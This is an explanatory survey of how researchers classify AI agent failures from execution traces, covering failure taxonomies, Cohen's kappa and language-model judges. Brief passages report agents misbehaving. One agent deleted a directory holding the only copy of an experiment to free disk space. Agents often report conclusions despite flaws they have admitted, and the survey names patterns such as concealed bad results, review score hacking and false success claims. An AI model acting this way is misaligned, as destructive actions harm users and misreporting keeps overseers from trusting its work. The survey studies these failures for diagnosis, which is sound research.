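# Classifying Why AI Agents Fail from Large Collections of Execution Traces

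## Traces, failure labels and how agreement is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and seeing the results. Agents repair software, operate computers and run scientific analyses, and they often fail. To find out why, researchers read records of these runs and sort the failures into types. At first they read a few hundred records by hand, but now they pass thousands to other language models that act as judges. Developers use the counts of each type to decide what to repair, and some researchers also use them to guess which failures a better model will remove. Both uses depend on sound labels, but even one short run can be hard to label.

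The language model in an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, gives it instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. This loop repeats until the model stops or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. Each turn of the loop is a step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits a step into a thought (the text the model writes before acting), an action, and an observation (what the environment returns). The full record of the steps is the trace, also called a trajectory, transcript, log or rollout.

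### One failed run, three labels

In an invented example, a small shop wants its revenue for March. The agent has eight steps to write the total, in euros, to answer.txt. The orders are in orders.csv, and a README explains the columns. Line 31 of the README states that amounts are in cents. The harness cuts off each tool output after 30 lines and adds a notice when it does.

| Step | Thought and action | Observation |
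|---|---|---|
| 1 | See what is there: list the folder | orders.csv, README |
| 2 | Find out what the columns mean: print the README | 30 lines, then "output shortened" |
| 3 | "Amounts are in euros": add up the March orders | 4,812,300 |
| 4 | "High for a small shop": look for duplicate orders | None found |
| 5 | "Maybe the date filter is wrong": try another date format | Error: date not recognised |
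| 6 | Run the same command again | The same error |
| 7 | Go back to the first date format | 4,812,300 |
| 8 | "The total is confirmed": write 4812300 to answer.txt and finish | Run ends |

The correct answer is 48,123 euros, and the run fails.

Someone who starts from the end of the trace will label the failure "wrong final answer", since that is the visible error. Someone who looks for where the failure began will choose step 3 and write "unfounded assumption about units". A third reader asks why the agent made that assumption, finds the shortened README, and writes "harness withheld information". All three labels are fair, but each suggests a different repair: a sanity check on the final number, a model that looks up units before it calculates, or a longer output limit. The third label is the least certain, because the agent might have ignored line 31 even with the whole README in view,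 and nobody can tell without running it again.

Step 6 repeats a step that had already failed, which is itself a failure mode. It added one step and did not change the result, but a count of repeated steps would still include it.

### What a pass/fail score leaves out

The test for this task records only that the answer was wrong. That is enough to rank agents but not to explain why they fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that a coding agent which fails on a minor syntax error gets the same score as one which fails by deleting an entire branch of the code. A pass can be just as uninformative. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which the disk was full, so the agent cleared the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, although that directory held the only copy of a long-running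 experiment.

Agents sometimes fail because the test is faulty. Kirgis and colleagues examined traces from 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service benchmark, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that worked for 270 steps and 36 hours on a task whose simulated events never fired, because the software connecting the benchmark to the agent was broken. Every model failed that task for the same reason, so the task looks very hard if you only see the scores.

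Somebody has to read more of the trace than its final step. In 84.1% of the failed software-engineering and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, that step looked correct by itself.

Reading whole traces is slow. The traces in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which come from systems of several cooperating agents, average more than 15,000 lines. Annotating the first 150 or so took each annotator over 20 hours, and the annotators spent about ten more hours settling disagreements. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 800 runs of agents doing scientific research, with logs that can exceed four million characters, and calls hand annotation at that depth "prohibitively expensive". Shi and colleagues had about 6,000 failed runs to classify. At an optimistic ten minutes per run, one reader would need 1,000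 hours, with no second reader to check the labels.

### Choices behind every classification

Anyone labeling traces must first decide how many labels a run may carry. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, gives each failed trace one primary label from MAST, Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, and records any others as secondary. Shi and colleagues allow up to three. Fei and colleagues set no cap and ended with 12,712 labels on 800 runs, about 16 per run, partly because their instructions asked the judge to find 25 to 40 distinct issues in a typical trace.

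Giving each run a single label makes the totals easy to read, because they add up to the number of failed runs, but it requires a rule for choosing among several true descriptions. That rule can affect the label more than the trace does. Under Shi and colleagues' definitions, a wrong short answer is a "Wrong Factual Answer" unless the number came from a calculation that ran to completion, which makes it a "Calculation Mismatch". The invented run is therefore a "Calculation Mismatch", though a hurried reader would call it a "Wrong Factual Answer". Allowing several labels per run avoids the forced choice, but a harmless repeated command then counts as much in the totals as the error that made the run fail.

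Labels can also apply to the whole run or to individual steps. Step labels need a definition of a wrong step, and Rahman and colleagues give a strict one with three conditions: the step must be a decision that changes something, not a passive look at the environment; it must be wrong given the evidence the agent had at that moment; and it must take the run off any path that could still solve the task. By this definition, step 2 of the invented trace can't be the first mistake, because printing a file is a passive look. Step 3 qualifies only because the agent could see the notice "output shortened". If the harness had shortened the README without a notice, the assumption about euros might have been reasonable, and the run would have failed with no clear mistake at that point.

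Real traces are similarly open to disagreement. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), three language models of different lineages judged 57 traces, 47 of them failed runs. All three agreed exactly on where the mistake lay in only 3 of the 57 traces.

The choice between labeling symptoms and labeling causes most affects how the counts can be used. Symptoms are easier to label reliably. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, detects timeouts, exceeded step limits and overflowing context mainly from signals that the running software emits, while it relies on a language model to infer reasoning errors from the trace. But the same cause can produce different symptoms. If the invented agent had been allowed seven steps instead of eight, it would have run out of steps before writing its answer, and the same mistaken assumption about units would have been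 labeled "step limit exceeded".

One symptom can also have several causes. In an example from Cemri and colleagues, an agent may lack a piece of information because another agent withheld it, because the agent ignored it, or because it dropped out of a long context. Rahman and colleagues therefore separate root mistakes, which start a problem, from downstream mistakes, which follow from an earlier one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45.1% of the 6,967 mistakes they classified, but their judge model labelled only 35% of these faulty actions as root mistakes. A team that fixed the most common type first would spend much of its effort on downstream mistakes.

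Fei and colleagues label each failure separately by the stage of research at which it appears and by its cause. An agent that fixes on one narrow hypothesis while planning and an agent that skims its own final draft make their mistakes at opposite ends of the project, but both are classed under "Cognitive Depth & Adaptability". The cause labels deserve some caution because the taxonomy assigns each of its 45 failure patterns to exactly one cause, so the judge's choice of pattern determines the cause. The label is therefore an interpretation that has not been tested by experiment on the individual run.

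The last choice is whether to label successful runs as well as failed ones. *Ask Your Advisor* and Shi and colleagues label only failures, which saves money but leaves no way to check whether a failure mode is related to failing. If agents repeat steps as often in successful runs as in failed ones, repetition is probably not what makes them fail. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise comparing how common each label is in failed and successful runs before drawing any conclusion. They treat a failure label that is more common in successful runs as a warning that its definition may be poor. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) makes this comparison with the MAST labels and concludes that verification failures, such as approving a wrong output, strongly predict task failure, although this is only a correlation.

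These choices determine what the totals count. The failure rate of a type is the fraction of all runs that fail in that way. Its failure share is the fraction of failed runs, or of all failure labels, that fall in that type. The failure distribution is the set of shares for all types. A type's rate and share can differ greatly. In the data of Fei and colleagues, the most common pattern is that an agent recognises a serious flaw in its own work and then reports the conclusion anyway. This occurred in 660 of 800 runs, a rate of 82.5%, but it accounts for only 5.2% of the 12,712 labels.

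### Cohen's kappa

If two people read the same traces and give different labels, the counts depend on who did the reading. Researchers therefore have several raters label the same sample independently and measure how often they match. The plain percentage of matches flatters them, because most failure modes are absent from most traces and two raters who keep answering "no" will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

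κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Beyond kappa* describes chance agreement as the agreement expected if each rater kept their own proportions of "yes" and "no" but the two raters' answers were independent. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as expected by chance.

Suppose two raters decide for 100 traces whether the agent repeated a failed step. Both say yes on 12 traces and both say no on 82, so they agree on 94%. Each rater also says yes on three traces where the other says no, which brings each rater's total to 15 yes and 85 no. By chance, they would both say yes on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of traces and both say no on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, for a total of 74.5%. Then κ = (0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.195 / 0.255, or about 0.76.

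A third rater who answered "no" every time without reading the traces would match either of the other two on 85% of the labels, with a κ of 0, so their 94% agreement is much less impressive than it sounds. Cemri and colleagues report nearly the same figures for their judge model, with 94% accuracy and a κ of 0.77 against expert labels. The judge found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked.

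κ also depends on how common the label is. The table keeps the raters at 94% agreement, with three disagreements in each direction, and changes only how often they say yes.

| Both yes | Both no | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 47 | 50.0% | 0.88 |
| 12 | 82 | 74.5% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 92 | 90.5% | 0.37 |
| 0 | 94 | 94.2% | −0.03 |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through similar cases, including one where κ is negative despite high agreement. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect arises when one outcome is very common, or when at least one rater strongly favours one answer. Both can happen when raters label agent failures.

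How to interpret a low κ on a rare label is disputed. One interpretation is that the raters can't recognise the failure. The last row of the table supports this, since the two raters never flagged the same trace. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* presents the opposing view that κ is calculated as if raters were always guessing. When two experts both say "no" because they can see that the failure is absent, their agreement therefore counts for little, and κ tends to understate agreement on rare categories. The four raw counts are more useful here than either argument, but few papers on agent failures report them for each label.

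Many papers report a single pooled κ instead, which can hide poor agreement on individual labels. Pooling usually means putting every yes/no decision about every label into one table. Suppose there are ten labels and 100 traces. On one common label, both raters say yes 40 times, both say no 54 times, and each says yes alone 3 times, for a κ of 0.88. On each of the other nine, each rater says yes twice but never on the same trace, so κ is slightly below zero. The pooled κ over all 1,000 decisions is 0.63, which most readers would consider respectable, even though nine of the ten labels are unreliable.

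Even if the raters each tossed a coin for the common label and never used the other nine, their expected counts would give a pooled κ of about 0.47. The pooled calculation assumes that a "yes" is equally likely for every label, so it counts the raters' shared knowledge of which label is common as agreement beyond chance.

In the study by Shi and colleagues, two panels of three annotators applied 18 labels to 182 failed runs. The pooled κ was 0.66, but six of the labels had a κ below 0.5, and one panel had never used three of those six. "Calculation Mismatch", the label that fits the invented trace, was among the six. Shi and colleagues merged all six into a category called "Others", in line with the advice in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* to compute and check κ for each category separately.

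A larger taxonomy makes such checks harder. Fei and colleagues report an aggregate κ of 0.85 among three experts who applied 45 patterns to 50 traces. In the full set of 800 runs, their judge found four of the patterns in fewer than 16 runs each. A sample of 50 would contain, on average, less than one case of each, too few to test whether two people would recognise it.

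## Failure categories made by people reading traces

Any count of failure types depends on the list of labels used. Cemri et al. and Fei et al. wrote their labels after reading traces, so that the labels would describe what agents did. Both teams used grounded theory, a method for turning notes on raw material into categories. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out the method in a 1967 book. *AgentRx* (2026), a study of where failed runs went wrong, used the same method to derive nine categories of root cause.

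### From notes to categories

The work begins with open coding, in which a reader goes through a trace without a preset list of codes and writes a short description, or code, next to each passage where something goes wrong. For the invented revenue run, the codes might include "assumes euros" and "repeats a failed command".

The next step is constant comparison. Each time readers reuse a code, they compare the new passage with the earlier ones. Suppose an agent in another trace opens the same file three times and reads it successfully each time. The code "repeats a step" would cover both this agent and the earlier one, but they may have little in common, since the earlier agent ignored an error message and this one seems to have lost track of what it had read. The reader can split the code, or keep it and write a definition wide enough for both. Readers record these decisions in notes, which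 grounded theorists call memos, and the team later uses them to group and define the codes.

Annotators stop reading at "theoretical saturation", when new traces add no new codes. This is a sensible stopping rule, but it only covers the kinds of trace that the team read. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that help to maintain industrial equipment, applied a 14-mode taxonomy, evidently MAST, to 881 traces, allowed up to two new failure modes per trace, and found failures that the 14 modes did not cover. Some of these may be old modes under new names, because asking for new modes usually produces some.

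### The fourteen failure modes of MAST

Cemri and colleagues collected more than 150 traces from five multi-agent systems, and six annotators read them. ChatDev and MetaGPT simulate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer. In HyperAgent, a planner hands out software repair work to specialised agents. In the AppWorld system, a supervisor directs several agents, each operating one everyday app, such as email or a music player. The team used AG2, a general framework, for mathematics problems. They chose systems with different aims and ways of communicating so that the failure modes would be less likely to reflect the quirks of one system.

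The reading produced 14 failure modes in three categories:

| Category | Failure mode | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobey task specification | The agents break a requirement stated in the task |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role |
| | Step repetition | The agents needlessly redo a step they had already completed |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out, and the agents return to an earlier state of the work |
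| | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents do not recognise when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | The dialogue starts over without good reason |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information instead of asking |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from its goal |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something that another agent needs |
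| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes a different one |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have met the goal or exchanged what they need |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check covers only part of it |
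| | Incorrect verification | Somebody checks the result but gets the check wrong |

Some failure modes are easy to recognise. One is disobeying the task specification, as when ChatDev was asked for a word game that picks a new word each day without a fixed word bank and wrote a program that used a fixed list. Another is incomplete verification, as when ChatDev's agents approved a chess program that compiled but that they had never tested against the rules of chess.

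Other passages fit several modes. In Cemri and colleagues' example of information withholding, an agent managing a phone app did not tell the supervisor the required username format, and the supervisor's logins kept failing. The supervisor never asked, so "fail to ask for clarification" also fits, and the repeated logins could count as step repetition. In their data, the three categories correlate only weakly (0.17 to 0.32), but correlations between individual modes reach 0.63. Cemri and colleagues warn that an automated labeller may confuse modes with similar symptoms.

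The category names imply more than their definitions do. A reader can see "step repetition" in a trace, but the label "system design issues" implies that whoever built the system is at fault. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that an agent which disobeys its task may be running on a model that follows instructions poorly. They concentrated, however, on patterns that better system design could reduce, which is hard to reconcile with a method meant to start without hypotheses. They tested some design changes experimentally, but the number of labels under "system design issues" doesn't by itself show how many of those failures a better model would also have avoided.

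### What the agreement rounds measured

Three annotators independently labelled five traces to test whether different people would apply the definitions the same way. They compared labels, settled disagreements and revised the taxonomy, then repeated the process twice with new traces. Cemri and colleagues report an average κ of 0.88 for the final rounds.

It is fair to leave the earliest labels out of that average, because the annotators later changed the definitions they had used. But the 0.88 measures agreement only after the annotators had discussed difficult cases together.

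The 0.88 is also based on very little data. Five traces and 14 modes give each annotator 70 yes/no decisions per round, so two more disagreements can lower κ by almost 0.1. For example, if two annotators each say yes 14 times, κ is 0.91 when they differ on two decisions and 0.82 when they differ on four. Rare modes are a bigger problem. Information withholding later made up less than 1% of the labels in the full dataset, so the 15 traces may not have contained any cases of it.

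The revisions can also raise κ by discarding information. Between rounds, the annotators sharpened definitions, which helps people see the same distinction, but they also added, removed and merged modes. Merging two modes that people confuse raises agreement because annotators no longer have to tell them apart.

A further round gave a κ of 0.79. This figure is more useful because the round covered new benchmarks and two systems that were not used to make the taxonomy, OpenManus and Magentic-One, and nobody adjusted the definitions to fit them. The definitions evidently carry over to other multi-agent systems, at least when the labellers know the definitions well. This round was also small. It probably covered only six traces, since the team's released set of human-labelled traces contains 21 and the first three rounds account for 15 of them.

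None of these rounds tested whether someone outside the team could reproduce the labels from the written definitions alone. Annotators who have argued over the hard cases together share many small decisions that the definitions don't record. A developer who downloads the taxonomy lacks those decisions and would probably agree with the team less well than its members did with one another.

Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. For example, if the harness silently cuts off the start of a conversation, all three annotators might blame the agent for the resulting confusion. The κ score cannot reveal a missing category either, because three people who answer "no" to all 14 questions agree fully even if the trace contains a failure that is not on the list.

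### Sorting by stage, module, skill or origin

MAST's labels come from conversations between agents. Fei and colleagues needed different labels because a research agent can fail in ways that do not appear in its messages. For example, its report may describe a method that its code never ran, which a reader can discover only by checking the code. Their experts therefore examined logs, code, data files and final reports.

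They sorted the resulting 45 patterns by stage and by root cause. The stages are planning, retrieval, execution, analysis, writing and review, with a separate group for eight patterns that span several stages. The four root-cause groups are claims that do not match the evidence (12 patterns), shallow thinking and failure to change course (13), shortcuts and concealed bad results (13), and engineering faults (7).

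Fei and colleagues' three experts reached a κ of 0.85 in the last of five rounds of labelling and revision. Their sample of 50 traces is much larger than the one Cemri and colleagues used, but Fei and colleagues describe only one sample for all five rounds. If the experts relabelled the same traces each time, part of the final agreement reflects what they remembered from earlier discussions. MAST's annotators avoided this by labelling new traces in every round.

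Agreement also varied with the kind of failure. Experts can agree more easily on whether a code file contradicts the report than on whether an agent thought too narrowly. Fei and colleagues therefore have less confidence in the patterns about the agent's thinking, which they call "Cognitive Depth & Adaptability" and which make up 27.6% of all their labels. This group includes their most common pattern, in which the agent recognises a serious flaw and reports the conclusion anyway. This pattern should be fairly easy to judge, since both the admission and the unchanged conclusion are in writing, but Fei and colleagues publish no agreement figures for individual patterns.

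People and a model both contributed to the taxonomy. Fei and colleagues first describe experts who recorded whatever failures they saw. In an appendix they add that a judge model, working without a list of patterns, wrote free-form reports on the traces, and that they derived the taxonomy from this phase. Both accounts can be true, in which case the kind of model that later applied the labels also helped to shape them. Fei and colleagues used a practical version of saturation to decide when to stop. They tracked how many reported problems fitted no pattern, added a pattern when such problems recurred, and froze the list when no new candidates appeared.

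Two of the 45 patterns probably came from what the researchers expected to find rather than from this process. "Review score hacking" occurs in one run and "hallucinated reviewing" in three, and Fei and colleagues call these cases borderline. They also note that the agents had little chance to exploit the judge's rubric because they never saw it. Including the two labels does no harm as long as nobody treats their place in the taxonomy as evidence that agents fail in these ways.

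Fei and colleagues found the same patterns in all eight combinations of model and harness, and inferred that the underlying weakness, a failure to check and revise one's own work, lies in the models. Their design can't separate the effects of the model from those of the harness, because six of the eight models ran in the same harness and no model ran in more than one. All eight agents also reviewed their own reports without being required to act on the review, which could produce the same pattern in very different models.

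*AgentDebug* introduces AgentErrorTaxonomy, which sorts failures by the part of the agent that went wrong: memory, reflection, planning, action or system-level operations. Its annotated failures come from household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), questions for a general assistant (GAIA) and a simulated online shop (WebShop). If an agent has separate components for these functions, a developer can use the label to find the one that needs repair. In many agents, though, one model writes the reflection, plan and action together, so the annotator has to interpret the text to decide which part failed.

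*TRACE* (Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) sorts failures by the ability the agent lacked. Using around 10,000 traces from four benchmarks, it distinguishes action–plan failures, monitoring failures and failures in evaluating the outcome, and links each type to skills such as self-correction, keeping track of the current state or following a policy. This suits people who train models, because training can target skills. But it risks making every failure look like a missing skill. If the harness in the invented run had shortened the README without notifying the agent, we could have learned little about the agent's skills from its error about units.

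Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraHorizon*, keep the appearance of a failure apart from its origin. Their agents experiment in artificial worlds to discover hidden rules, such as how an alien species with three sets of genes inherits its traits. From reading traces by hand, they defined eight manifestations, or visible forms of failure:

- repetitive looping
- premature convergence on one hypothesis
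- incoherent planning
- misaligned tool usage
- memory issues
- uncontrolled experiments, which change several things at once
- error propagation
- environment mis-modelling, a wrong picture of how the world works

They trace these failures to "in-context locking", in which an agent gets stuck on its early habits and assumptions, or to a gap in the model's basic capabilities, such as planning or memory. In their scheme, looping comes only from locking and memory issues come only from a capability gap, while misaligned tool usage can come from either.

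The split is useful because it allows for the same visible failure having different origins, but the evidence for those origins is thin. To support the idea of locking, Luo and colleagues plot token entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and find that it falls during runs of one model, GLM-4.5. Entropy could fall because the agent is stuck or because it is learning how its environment works. Comparing runs that loop with runs that do not would help distinguish these explanations.

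The scheme also has no category for failures caused by the harness. Luo and colleagues' harness discards the oldest messages once a conversation has more than 200. If an agent then asks for information it had earlier, the labelling instructions count this as a sign of memory issues, which the scheme can attribute only to a gap in the model's capabilities. Anyone who used these labels to predict which failures a better model will fix would include some that changing the harness's settings could remove.

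### One repeated command under four schemes

In step 6 of the invented run, the agent repeats a command that has just returned an error. The table shows how a reader might label this step using the published categories of four of the schemes.

| Scheme | Likely label | What the label draws attention to |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Step repetition | The system's design, for instance a harness that allows identical commands |
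| Fei and colleagues | "Cognitive Anchoring & Re-planning Failure" or "Environment Interaction Failure" | The agent's reluctance to change course, or its handling of the command line |
| AgentErrorTaxonomy | A reflection or memory error | The part of the agent that should have made use of the error message |
| Luo and colleagues | Repetitive looping or error propagation | A habit formed earlier in the run, possibly combined with a lack of ability |

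Even MAST's label, the most obvious one, does not fit perfectly. Its definition refers to repeating steps that the agents had already completed, and a command that ended in an error was arguably never completed. Most annotators would probably use the label anyway, and groups settle small decisions like this in discussion.

In Fei and colleagues' scheme, the root cause assigned to a repeated failed action depends on why the annotator thinks the agent repeated it. The failure counts as shallow thinking if the annotator thinks the agent was persisting with an approach that couldn't work, and as an engineering fault if the annotator thinks it misread the error message. Their example of shallow thinking is an agent that kept loading a large PDF as images after the first attempt had failed, until the run crashed. The command and its output look identical in both cases, so the annotator has to rely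 on the agent's stated reasons, which may be missing from the trace.

AgentErrorTaxonomy raises a similar difficulty. It classifies a failure as one of reflection if the agent read the error but drew no lesson from it, and as one of memory if the error was no longer in the agent's context. In Luo and colleagues' scheme, a repeated failing command fits both looping and error propagation, but looping has one possible origin and error propagation has two. Similar terms also mean different things in different schemes. Luo and colleagues use "error propagation" for an error that keeps recurring, while Fei and colleagues use "Cascading Error Propagation" for a small early error that spoils later work.

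Other papers put loops in different categories. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) classifies them as a control-flow failure, and *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), which is based on 104 failed runs, classifies them as a planning failure. *TRAIL* (2025) files repeated tool calls under "resource abuse". *BenchTrace* (2026) counts a loop as a failure of strategy and ignoring an explicit warning as a failure of operation, so an agent that repeats a command right after an error seems to fit both categories.

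These differences make it risky to compare percentages across studies. Step repetition's 15.7% in Cemri and colleagues' dataset is a failure share, since MAST's 14 percentages add up to 100, while the anchoring pattern's 20.2% in Fei and colleagues' dataset is a failure rate. As a share of labels, anchoring comes to about 1.3%. Comparing that with 15.7% is still unfair, because Fei and colleagues' judge attached around 16 labels to each run, and its definition of anchoring covers only some of the behaviour that MAST counts as repetition.

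The counting rule alone can change an error type's reported share of failures from 0% to 50%. Imagine 100 failed runs that each end in a wrong total. Each run contains one wrong assumption about units and one repeated command, which the agent abandons at the next step and which doesn't affect the total. An annotator who labels both errors will report that repetition makes up 50% of all failures. If each run had 16 labels, as in Fei and colleagues' data, and only one was for repetition, its share would be about 6%. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed traces, counts only the first unsuccessful subtask in each run and leaves out errors that the agent corrects without affecting the result. Under that rule, repetition's share would be 0%.

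A difference between two published failure distributions is therefore weak evidence that the agents differ. Comparing two agents, or an older model with a newer one, requires labeling both sets of traces with the same definitions and counting rule.

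## Labelling thousands of traces with a language model

Reading traces closely enough to write a taxonomy takes people hours, so most large studies have a language model label the traces using the finished definitions. Cemri and colleagues used o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to apply MAST to 1,642 traces. This cost about $1.80 per trace on average, or just under $3,000 in total. The cost rose with trace length, from $0.37 for a run of the AppWorld system to $4.14 for one of OpenManus.

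### Turning traces into counts

Researchers first turn each trace into text that the judge can process. They number the messages, clip very long outputs, and shorten or split any trace too long for the judge to process at once. Each of these changes can destroy evidence. If a cleaning script trimmed every tool output in the invented revenue run, it would remove the notice "output shortened", and the judge would label the trace as if the agent had read the whole README. If the script split the trace after step 4, the wrong total would be in one piece and the assumption behind it in the other.

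Kirgis and colleagues advise checking, before any labelling, that the traces still contain the instructions, actions and outcomes that the question depends on. Some traces may also never get usable labels. Shi and colleagues had none for 1.6% of their traces after up to three retries, mostly because the traces were too long. The loss is small, but it mostly affects the longest runs, which may fail in different ways from the rest.

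Researchers also decide what to show the judge besides the trace. Shi and colleagues supplied the task, the test code, its output and a reference solution. This helps the judge identify what went wrong, but also makes it more likely to treat the test as correct. When Cemri and colleagues studied which labels went with failure, they didn't show the judge whether each run had succeeded, since a judge that is told a run failed may report more mistakes.

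Shi and colleagues define each label with a short description, a decision procedure and a list of exclusions. The exclusions matter most where two labels nearly overlap. For example, a run that passed an earlier check but failed the final test is a "False Success Claim" if the agent improvised the check, and a "Hidden-Test Regression" if the check came with the task. Hand-labelled examples also help. When Cemri and colleagues added some to the prompt, the judge's agreement with experts rose from a κ of 0.58 to 0.77.

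The judge must also quote evidence for each label. For an "Algorithmic Bug", it has to quote the faulty line of code or a failing test that pinpoints the defect. It may not infer a bug just because the run failed. The quotation lets a person check the label without rereading the trace, though they still have to decide whether the quoted passage explains the failure.

Next, people label a sample of traces, and the researchers adjust the definitions until the judge's labels come close to the human ones. Small changes in wording can have large effects. When Shi and colleagues instructed their judge at length to prefer "Agent Timeout" over other labels, it stopped using that label. It did much better with the short original definition. They also tried a separate call for each label, which took 12 times as many calls and gave worse results than one prompt with all the definitions. They think the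 single prompt works better because it forces the judge to choose a shortlist from competing labels.

They made 14 rounds of such changes, then measured the judge's agreement with people (κ = 0.51) on the same 182 traces they had used for tuning. Kirgis and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on a separate set, because definitions tuned on one sample may fit that sample better than they fit others.

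Finally, the judge labels the whole collection and the researchers count the labels. Shi and colleagues used their judge even for "Agent Timeout", although the harness can record when it stops a run. The label did not meet their threshold for reliability.

### What o1 found in 1,642 multi-agent runs

The collection that Cemri and colleagues labelled, MAST-Data, covers seven multi-agent systems and includes successful runs. The tasks are programming, mathematics, general knowledge and general assistance. Four modes account for 53% of the labels:

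- step repetition (15.7%)
- a mismatch between reasoning and action (13.2%)
- not recognising when to stop (12.4%)
- disobeying the task specification (11.8%)

The rarest failure modes are withholding information (0.85%), disobeying a role (1.5%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and restarting the conversation (2.2%). Three of these four concern communication between agents, which is surprising in a study of why cooperating agents fail. The category "inter-agent misalignment" still totals 32%, but mostly because it includes modes that a single agent could also show, such as taking an action that doesn't match its reasoning.

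These shares depend heavily on which runs went into the collection. It includes 400 programming runs with two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7b, each used in both ChatDev and MetaGPT. With Qwen, the judge found that the agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 of 100 ChatDev runs but only 3 of 100 MetaGPT runs. This failure made up 32% of all labels on those ChatDev runs and 1% on the MetaGPT runs, although the model and benchmark were the same. If Cemri and colleagues had collected more MetaGPT runs and fewer ChatDev runs, one of their four most common modes might have looked uncommon.

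Weak models also weigh more than strong ones when all labels are pooled, because their runs receive more labels. The 200 CodeLlama runs have 1,381 labels, almost seven each, while Qwen runs have about 2.5 each, so one CodeLlama run counts nearly three times as much as one Qwen run. The overall percentages describe this collection well enough, but they are a poor guide to how often multi-agent systems in general fail in each way.

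Cemri and colleagues also compared successful with failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. Two failure modes, not recognising when to stop and withholding information, appeared only in failed runs, so they concluded that some modes are more "fatal" than others. Their percentages fit a sample of 30 runs per system, in which case the conclusion rests on about four runs for the first mode and two for the second. In the same data, disobeying the task specification was twice as common in MetaGPT's successful runs as in its failed ones (33% against 17%). By Kirgis and colleagues' rule of thumb, this should cast doubt on that mode's definition, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance.

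### Frontier models on hard tasks

Shi and colleagues studied much stronger agents, using failed runs of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks from 45 benchmarks. Each model ran in its maker's own harness and in Terminus-2, a harness that works with models from any company. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could give each run zero to three labels.

The number of labels changes several times during the study. Shi and colleagues drafted 16 labels, but their annotators applied 18. People could not apply six of these consistently, so Shi and colleagues dropped them and had the judge apply the other 12. For six of those 12, the judge did not agree with people well enough. The final results therefore show six labels separately and combine the six that failed this check as "Others", a name that Shi and colleagues also use for the six they dropped earlier.

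The table gives the lowest and highest rate of each label among the six combinations of model and harness.

| Label | What happened | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong Factual Answer | The agent gave a short answer, and it was wrong | 23.2–27.3% |
| Algorithmic Bug | The approach was reasonable, but the code had a specific defect | 15.3–22.5% |
| Hidden-Test Regression | The tests supplied with the task passed, and the hidden tests failed | 4.9–10.0% |
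| Silent Deliverable | The agent finished without producing the required output | 1.4–7.3% |
| Environment Block | A missing tool, file or connection stopped the agent | 2.9–9.3% |
| Syntax / Language Error | The code could not be parsed or compiled | 0.6–1.4% |
| Others | One of the six labels on which the judge was less reliable | 16.7–24.3% |

The reported number of runs varies too. The headline figure is 6,028, the method description gives 5,898, and the rows of the results add up to 5,889. The largest gap is just over 2%, too small to change the ranking of the main labels.

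Shi and colleagues interpret the three most common labels as signs of a persistent "capability gap" in task understanding, subject knowledge and reasoning. They may be right, but the labels are weak evidence for it. "Wrong Factual Answer" describes how a run ended, so an agent that misread a table and an agent that never knew the fact would both receive it. The label can also apply only to tasks that ask for a short answer, so its high rate partly reflects how many benchmarks in the collection are of that kind.

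Many failed runs have no label. For each combination of model and harness, the label percentages add up to between 79% and 86%. Since one run can carry several labels, at least 14% of the failed runs in every combination have none, and at least 18% overall. The invented revenue run could end up without a label, because its proper label, "Calculation Mismatch", was among the first six labels removed and "Wrong Factual Answer" does not apply to it. The judge could still choose "False Success Claim", since the agent took its repeated total as confirmation, and the run would then be counted under "Others".

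The standard that Shi and colleagues used to tune the judge also affects the counts. Each run probably had one reader from each of the two panels, and when they disagreed, the "yes" counted, on the reasoning that a reader who can point to concrete evidence probably saw something the other missed. This rule makes sense for failures that are easy to overlook in a long trace, but less so for labels that require interpretation, where the "yes" may come from a reader who applies the label too freely.

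This rule can have a large effect on the counts. In the earlier example of two raters and 100 traces, both said yes on 12 traces and each said yes alone on three. Under this rule the label applies to 18 traces, including six that one rater had rejected. If both raters had to agree, it would apply to 12. A judge tuned to the first standard should therefore find the failure more often than one tuned to the second, even though the traces and raters are the same.

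### Searching traces for specific behaviour

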